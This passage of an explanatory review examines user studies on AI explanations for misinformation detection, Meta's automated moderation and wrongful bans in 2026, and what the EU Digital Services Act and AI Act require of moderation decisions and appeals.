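Explanations can also be too persuasive. Si and colleagues compared language models with search engines as fact-checking aids in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. People who read a model's explanation worked faster than people who read search results and were about as accurate overall. But they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong, because its fluency gave them less reason to look further.

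Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, studied more directly how persuasive explanations are, by leaving out the system's final verdict. GPT-4o wrote two explanations for each claim from PolitiFact. The content explanation discussed the claim's language and structure, and the social explanation discussed the claim's setting and the speaker's job, party and record of truthfulness. Each explanation argued either that the claim was true or that it was false.

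In the first study, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. The table shows how often they were right, and how useful they found the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanations shown | Accuracy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | |
| Content only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People who saw conflicting explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw none, but they rated the explanations as more useful than people who saw only one kind did. Although people were most accurate with the best-rated design, a platform that used ratings to choose between conflicting explanations and a single kind would have picked the conflicting ones, even though people were less accurate with them.

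The second study tested 231 people on claims about COVID-19 and politics, and showed the two explanations one after the other. Depending on the topic and the order, people were right 69% to 78% of the time when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted. People who saw no explanations were right 48% of the time on COVID-19 and 56% on politics, but Gong and colleagues left this group out of their statistical tests. Still, with only two possible answers, 22% is far below chance, so the conflicting explanations seem to have led people to the wrong answer.

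Gong and colleagues recommend that systems align the two kinds of explanation, but their data give serious reason for caution. When GPT-4o gave a final verdict on the larger pool of claims from which they drew, it was right for only 43.7% of the claims whose explanations agreed, compared with 87.2% of those whose explanations conflicted. The participants' 85% accuracy suggests that the agreeing explanations they saw mostly pointed to the right answer, but in the larger pool, agreement would have made explanations look most convincing for the claims on which the model was least reliable.

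Gong and colleagues partly recognize this danger, warning that rewriting one explanation to match the other could make a system appear more confident than it should. The researchers did not show participants a verdict because it might have made them read the explanations less carefully. The studies therefore measure how explanations affect accuracy, but not how people respond to right and wrong advice.

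### Can people catch the mistakes of a readable model?

Explanations may fail because they describe a black-box model inaccurately. If so, an inherently interpretable model should help, since people can see what it computes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by asking participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some participants could see the model's inputs and weights, while others saw only its predictions.

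People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

This finding concerns people who use a model to make a decision, as the participants did when pricing apartments. A moderator with a minute per post is in a similar position. The finding does not undermine the case for readable models in debugging, where a developer who finds "tass" among a classifier's largest weights is looking for faults in the model.

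The propaganda experiment with ProtoTEx, the prototype classifier, had a similar result. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw its prediction and example sentences usually agreed with it. Its interpretable design did not stop them from relying on it too much, although the experiment does not show whether the examples or the prediction misled them.

None of the experiments described here gave one group post-hoc explanations and another group an inherently interpretable misinformation classifier for the same posts, so they cannot be used to rank the two approaches. Mohseni and colleagues come closest, but their conditions mix the approaches. Their word heatmaps showed attention weights from inside the classifiers, while the scores for articles and sources came partly from attention and partly from a surrogate, a set of decision trees trained to imitate a neural network. Each explanation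 also described one or two of the four classifiers, but the verdict was an average of all four, so a heatmap could have come from a classifier that had reached the opposite verdict.

A fair comparison would need two classifiers that make the same mistakes on the test posts. Otherwise, people might do better with one simply because its verdicts were better.

### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Schmitt and colleagues found that explanations raised trust, Bezzaoui and colleagues found that they did not, and Gong and colleagues did not ask about trust in a verdict. Explanations can also change behaviour without increasing reported trust. Schmitt and colleagues cite an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which explanations made warnings about fake news more effective, although people did not report trusting the warnings more.

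Expertise also matters. The journalists started at 0.88, so they had little to gain from a system that was right 75% of the time, and they were better at resisting its errors. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this partly to the journalists having higher media literacy, but their table of averages shows crowdworkers scoring slightly higher, at 5.73 out of 7 compared with 5.67 for journalists. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own skills, such as identifying misinformation in news, and these self-ratings may matter less than actual ability.

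Experts can also reject correct advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in teams, each with two AI teammates. The players agreed on an answer, then saw the AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and could change their minds. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were particularly likely to make this mistake.

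Gong and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that people weigh the effort of understanding an explanation against what they expect to gain from it. The web articles that Mohseni and colleagues collected averaged about 1,000 words. Studying a heatmap of an article that long takes time, and it shows the reader which words affected the score but not whether the story is true. A reader may reasonably ignore the heatmap and judge the headline instead.

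An explanation takes less effort to use when it contains a fact the reader can check. The free-text explanations in the simulated classifier drew on fact-checks, so they could include information from outside the article, while highlights only mark words within it. In the trivia experiment, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Participants in the simulated-classifier experiment asked for similar help, most often information about an article's source. About 69% of their answers on how they judge an article mentioned the source's reputation.

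This account fits the results, but none of the experiments varied only how easy the explanation was to check. Free-text explanations also differ from heatmaps in length, fluency and familiarity. Checkable details can also mislead people. Gor and colleagues found that the players trusted explanations with quotes and words that resembled the question, but coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right.

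### Remedies

One simple remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance, even when the system also gave explanations. Participants in the experiments with the simulated news classifier and the trivia players already decided first, so people may follow wrong advice more often on a platform where the verdict appears first than they did in these experiments.

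One drawback of deciding first is that once people have committed to an answer, any support for it can make them less willing to change it, as the trivia teams show. Deciding first also takes longer, because a moderator has to judge every flagged post without help before seeing the classifier's verdict.

Srinivasan and Thomason propose adapting the explanation to the user's current trust. In their experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI system after each one. The system gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses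 did not reduce underreliance.

The approach also worked when a real language model gave the advice, but a platform would find it hard to copy. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the correct answer after every problem, which gave them grounds for adjusting their trust. Moderators seldom learn so quickly whether a decision was right. The researchers also tried to estimate people's trust from their behaviour instead of repeatedly asking them, but the estimates were not accurate enough.

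The system also argues against its own advice because the user trusts it, whether or not the advice is doubtful, so it will sometimes argue against a correct verdict. The method can improve decisions, but it does not make the classifier more transparent, because explanations selected for their effect on the reader do not show how the model reached its answer.

Si and colleagues showed people a language model's explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People relied less on the model's wrong answers, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine. Adding the model's explanations to the search results did not help either.

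Practice may help if people find out when they were wrong. Over the rounds of the trivia tournament, the error rate on questions that humans and AI answered together fell from 28% to 18%. Ventura and colleagues found no such improvement over 15 skin lesions. How well people's trust matched the system's performance varied much more with the cases they saw than with the introduction they had received. A moderator who happens to see a run of correct flags first may likewise overestimate the classifier.

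People may also do better if they can act on an explanation. Schmitt and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which wrong predictions often made people less accurate, but people improved when they could interact with those predictions. A concept bottleneck allows this kind of interaction because a moderator can correct a concept and see the score change. To test whether this prevents overreliance, an experiment would have to include posts for which the model gets every concept right but the verdict wrong, since correcting concepts cannot help with those.

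## What moderators, users and the law need from an explanation

Most participants in those experiments judged a few items and lost nothing by being wrong. A professional moderator may judge hundreds of posts in a shift, and a user can lose an audience or a business over a single decision. In the European Union, users also have a legal right to reasons for such decisions, so a platform there cannot just choose whichever explanation its software produces most easily.

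### Who reviews an automated decision

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how social media companies usually divide moderation work. Automated systems immediately remove content that they flag with high confidence. Trained reviewers handle the less certain flags, user reports, and appeals.

The automated share of moderation has grown, as York and McSherry (2026) describe in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed before anyone saw it. In 2020, platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and far more misinformation, and they relied much more on automation. The EFF asked them at the time to treat this as temporary, but it became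 permanent.

In 2025, Meta also ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with user-written Community Notes. A note appears under a post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, and it does not reduce the post's reach. An American user whose post receives a note can read the objection, and the note imposes no restriction that needs explaining, although Meta's classifiers can still restrict the post under other rules.

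People may also have less say in appeals. According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of employees, including people who did that work. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

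These percentages do not show how often the tools are wrong. If staff made 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, the tools would make 87, and if staff made 10, the tools would make about 9. Outsiders have struggled to get better figures because platforms have often refused to give details about automated moderation or made misleading statements about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

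### The wrongful bans of 2026

Constantin retells a *New York Times* report on people who lost their accounts by mistake. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told Hanson that the accounts had broken its rules on fraud and deception and that it would delete them. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

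Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, then restored it a second time. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

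None of these cases was about misinformation, and Roberts said Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. The cases therefore can't show how often misinformation classifiers make mistakes, or whether the new system is worse than the old one. They are better evidence of what people need after a mistake. Hanson learned which rules she had supposedly broken, but Constantin mentions no post or message that Meta identified as the breach. Rodney needed to know which upload Meta objected to and when it had appeared, because this would have pointed to the hackers. Scores for the words or pixels in the upload would not have helped her.

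### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Council of the EU (2022) published in its final form, requires a statement of reasons whenever a platform restricts something a user posted because it is illegal or breaks the platform's own rules. Article 17 covers removing or demoting a post, cutting off payments, and suspending an account. The statement must include:

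- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances that the platform relied on
- whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or rule in question, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The statement must be easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". It must also give the user enough information to appeal effectively.

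Article 17 does not mention a model's score, its threshold or the words that affected the score. A platform can disclose its use of automation in a sentence such as "Our systems detected this post automatically." Most of the statement concerns the post and the rule, so explanation as justification, described in the first section, matters more here than an account of how a classifier reached its score.

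The platform's duty to give the user a statement begins when the restriction does, however the platform imposed it. This is a problem when platforms temporarily demote posts that a classifier predicts to be misinformation. If the demotion is based on the platform's rules, the platform owes the user a statement before any fact-checker has examined the claim, when it may have nothing to cite except the prediction.

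### One removal, three explanations

Suppose a platform removes the hot-water post from the first section under an invented rule against false health advice. It could send the author one of three explanations:

- A LIME word list: "confirm" 0.36, "Doctors" 0.27, "virus" 0.05.
- A concept score sheet: no source cited, sensational wording, promises a cure; probability of "misleading" 0.86.
- A written reason: "The post claims that sipping hot water washes the virus into the stomach. Drinking water does not remove a virus from the throat, and our rules forbid false health advice."

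| The statement must give | Word list | Concept sheet | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction, its scope and duration | No | No | No |
| The facts relied on | Partly, if faithful | Partly, if the concepts are right | Only if the false claim was the basis |
| The use of automation | Only by implication | Only by implication | No |
| The rule and why the post breaks it | No | Only if the rule concerns these properties | Yes |
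| How to appeal | No | No | No |

None of the three is a complete statement of reasons. A template could easily fill in the restriction, the use of automation and the route of appeal, because the platform already knows them, but explaining why the post breaks the rule is hard.

The word list fails at this because the rule does not forbid the word "confirm", and the author cannot tell from the list which statement is false. An author who understood the scores could argue on appeal that the classifier had reacted to the opening phrase instead of the advice, but few users would know what the scores mean.

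The concept sheet gives the author something specific to dispute. If the post did link to a source, the author can say so, and a moderator can correct the concept and recompute the score. But the platform forbids false health advice, not unsourced posts, and a post can have all three properties and still be true. The sheet would come much closer to satisfying Article 17 if the concepts matched the rule. For example, a platform that prohibited advertising cures without a named ingredient could list exactly that property, but no such concept can establish whether medical advice is correct.

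The written reason explains the breach best, but whether it also gives the facts the platform relied on depends on how the platform made the decision. If a moderator removed the post after checking the advice and finding it false, the reason is accurate, and the classifier only flagged the post for review. If the classifier removed the post on its own because of the phrase "Doctors confirm it!!", the written reason gives a ground that played no part in the decision.

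On a strict reading of "relied on", that statement would be defective, and a platform that removes posts automatically would need a faithful explanation. On a looser reading, any true and sufficient ground would do. The strict reading fits the purpose of the article better, since an author who rewrote the advice to address the stated reason could have the corrected post removed too. But it would be very hard to enforce, because neither the author nor a court could detect the mismatch without testing the classifier.

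A statement for this post would therefore work best if a person checked the claim first. The platform could then give the written reason along with a link to the evidence, the text of the rule and a plain sentence about the classifier's role. The word scores could stay in the platform's records for developers and auditors.

### Appeals and error rates

A platform may make its first decision automatically, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars automated tools from making them alone. It also gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Small companies are exempt from this article but must still give reasons.

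The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so these rules appear to cover them. Constantin describes the rejection of their appeal as automated, which would conflict with Article 20 if no qualified person supervised it. Article 20 also requires platforms to tell complainants about other ways to challenge the decision, which is hard to reconcile with a bare statement that no further review is possible.

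"Supervision" could include very cursory review. If the platform imagined in the first section restricted all 58,500 posts it flags in a day and 2% of their authors complained, staff would have 1,170 complaints to decide. This would take about six hours at 18 seconds each, roughly the time Calabrese and colleagues measured for ordinary moderation decisions, or 195 hours at ten minutes each, which is enough time to look up a medical claim. A platform that chose the shorter review might satisfy the wording of the article, but its staff would have little basis for overruling the classifier. The earlier experiments suggest that many people in this position accept fluent but wrong advice.

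Users who lose a complaint can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. The process is free or nearly free for them, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but the decision does not bind the platform. Users can also go to court at any stage. A court deciding whether the hot-water post broke the rule would need the post, the rule and medical evidence. It would need to know how the classifier works only if someone alleged, for instance, that the classifier treated one party's supporters more harshly.

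Article 15 of the Act also requires annual reports on moderation, which must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools and the number of decisions that platforms reversed after complaints. But an accuracy figure can be misleading. The imagined classifier is right about roughly 95% of all posts, yet about 85% of its flags are wrong. A program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Readers need the share of restrictions that are wrong, preferably broken down by language and type of content. Reversals give only a rough idea of that share, because many people never complain.

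### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply?

The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that sounds closer to what interpretability researchers have in mind. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

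The right covers only decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Act's final list of high-risk systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes neither disinformation detection nor content moderation. Its closest entry covers systems meant to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. While the Act was in draft, some researchers assumed that disinformation detectors would count as high-risk.

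An ordinary misinformation classifier would not normally be intended to influence elections, even if its decisions affected political debate. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat general recommender systems similarly. According to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European pro-democracy organisation EPD, the draft excludes these systems, even though they can influence political opinions, because a system must be aimed at influencing elections to be included. EPD wants the Commission to clarify how the guidelines apply to moderation systems that a platform specifically tunes to suppress or promote electoral content. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

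Another entry on the list, which could matter for appeals, covers AI that helps courts or alternative dispute resolution bodies interpret facts and apply the law. A certified dispute body that used a language model this way might therefore be using a high-risk system, even though the platform's classifier was not one.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones the main rules on high-risk systems in the Annex III list to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It does not name Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone could use the right before December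 2027.

Data protection law may help some users sooner. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on the algorithmic society, points out that Article 86 applies only when a person has no right to an explanation under other EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A ban that closes someone's business could well qualify, while a brief demotion of one post probably would not.

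The Digital Omnibus may be more useful to auditors than Article 86 is to users. It puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the AI Act for systems built into very large platforms, and lets the office order companies to provide access to those systems and explanations of them. An auditor with that access could run tests that users cannot, such as swapping party names in thousands of posts. But the power covers only compliance with the AI Act, which imposes few duties on classifiers that are not high-risk.

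### Professional moderators with structured explanations

Calabrese and colleagues tested explanations on people who moderate for a living. They recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat and had each of them judge 2,400 English posts from a hate speech dataset. Each moderator saw 800 posts in each of three formats:

- the post alone
- the post with a general description of the rule it supposedly broke
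- the post with coloured tags on the relevant words, for example marking "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison

In each format, 80% of the posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke the rules but had a wrong explanation, and 10% did not break the rules. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order of the formats and which posts appeared in each.

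| Format | Effect on time per post | Share of moderators who were faster | Share who were slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | +0.02 s (not significant) | 20% | 28% |
| Tagged words | −1.34 s | 36% | 12% |

Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. On the imagined platform, with 58,500 flags a day, that would save about 22 of 295 hours of work. The three moderators who were slower with tags all saw that format first, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

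Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even for harmless posts and posts with wrong explanations, where the tags could have misled people. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study of crowdworkers in which wrong explanations seemed able to change people's minds about hate speech. Experience with the rules may protect professionals, although the two studies also differ in other ways. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because it compares professionals' decisions with crowdworkers' labels.

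In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. When the explanations were tags, 60% consistently used them. Only 8% did so with the general rule, which most looked at only when in doubt. Moderators are unlikely to read a paragraph of policy if a platform attaches the same one to every flag.

Calabrese and colleagues used human annotations for the tags in this study because the best available model for producing them had an F1 of about 53%, which they considered too low for a fair test. The experiment supports explanations that connect particular words to particular parts of a rule, but it provides no evidence about LIME or SHAP, whose scores lack that connection.

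Misinformation is also harder to tag usefully. A moderator who knows the rules can see that "are parasites" is dehumanising. A tag on "the virus washes into your stomach" would identify the claim, but the moderator would still have to check whether it was true, which takes much longer than 18 seconds. The experiment also included few false alarms, since 90% of its posts broke the rules.

### What the EFF and the Oversight Board want

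Six of York and McSherry's eight recommendations are for companies. Companies should use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them. They should disclose when and how they use it, audit it regularly for bias, hold their contractors to the same standards, and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to appeal and supply context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. The last two are for lawmakers, who should not require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression.

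On appeals, this goes further than the Digital Services Act, which only requires staff to supervise the decision. None of the recommendations includes word scores or an interpretable model. York and McSherry are more concerned with errors that affect whole groups. They cite documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which say that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts were deleted. Explaining a single deletion would not reveal such a pattern, so audits have to compare error rates across languages.

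The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into language models in October 2026. Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design such systems, including when they should pass a case to a person
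- how to let them take account of context without bias or invented content
- how well they handle images, video, audio and languages with little training data
- how to be more open with users, including about appeals
- how to test and audit them

The Board expects language models to give users better explanations, but it also warns about bias, invented content and difficulty with sarcasm. Those risks affect the explanations as well as the verdicts. A language model could give a specific, polite but wrong reason for every removal, and a user who refuted that reason might not have addressed the actual cause. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it could test for this by changing the feature named in each reason and checking whether the verdict changes.

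### Do detailed reasons help people evade the rules?

Platforms can argue that detailed reasons teach people how to avoid detection, which is a serious objection to publishing word scores. Whoever wrote the hot-water post could delete "Doctors confirm it!!" to lower the score from 0.86 to 0.20, then repost the same false advice. The concept sheet has a similar weakness, since the writer could add an irrelevant link to remove "no source cited".

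The written reason reveals less about how to evade the classifier. An author who responds to it honestly has to withdraw the claim about hot water, as the platform wanted. The author could instead rephrase the claim, but would have to guess which wording gets past the classifier. The risk of evasion is therefore a stronger argument against explanations that expose a classifier's shortcuts than against written reasons, which users need most.

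Secrecy also gives a platform only limited protection, because someone with several accounts can post variations of a text and see which ones the platform restricts. For a 20-word post, deleting a different word each time takes only 20 attempts. Detailed reasons would still make this easier and would help people who have only one account.

The Digital Services Act addresses the objection only in part. Platforms do not have to give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam, and the reasons they give for other restrictions need only be as specific as reasonably possible. There is no similar exemption for political propaganda. Such an exemption would be risky, because a platform would have to decide that a user was a propagandist before withholding the reasons the user needs to contest that decision.

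The balance also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the imagined platform restricted every post it flagged and, to frustrate propagandists, withheld its reasons, most of the people denied an explanation would have done nothing wrong. A platform with a much more accurate classifier would have a better case for secrecy.

A platform could measure the risk by randomly giving some users a specific reason and others only the name of the rule. It could then compare how many users in each group repost the same false claim in new words and how many successfully appeal.
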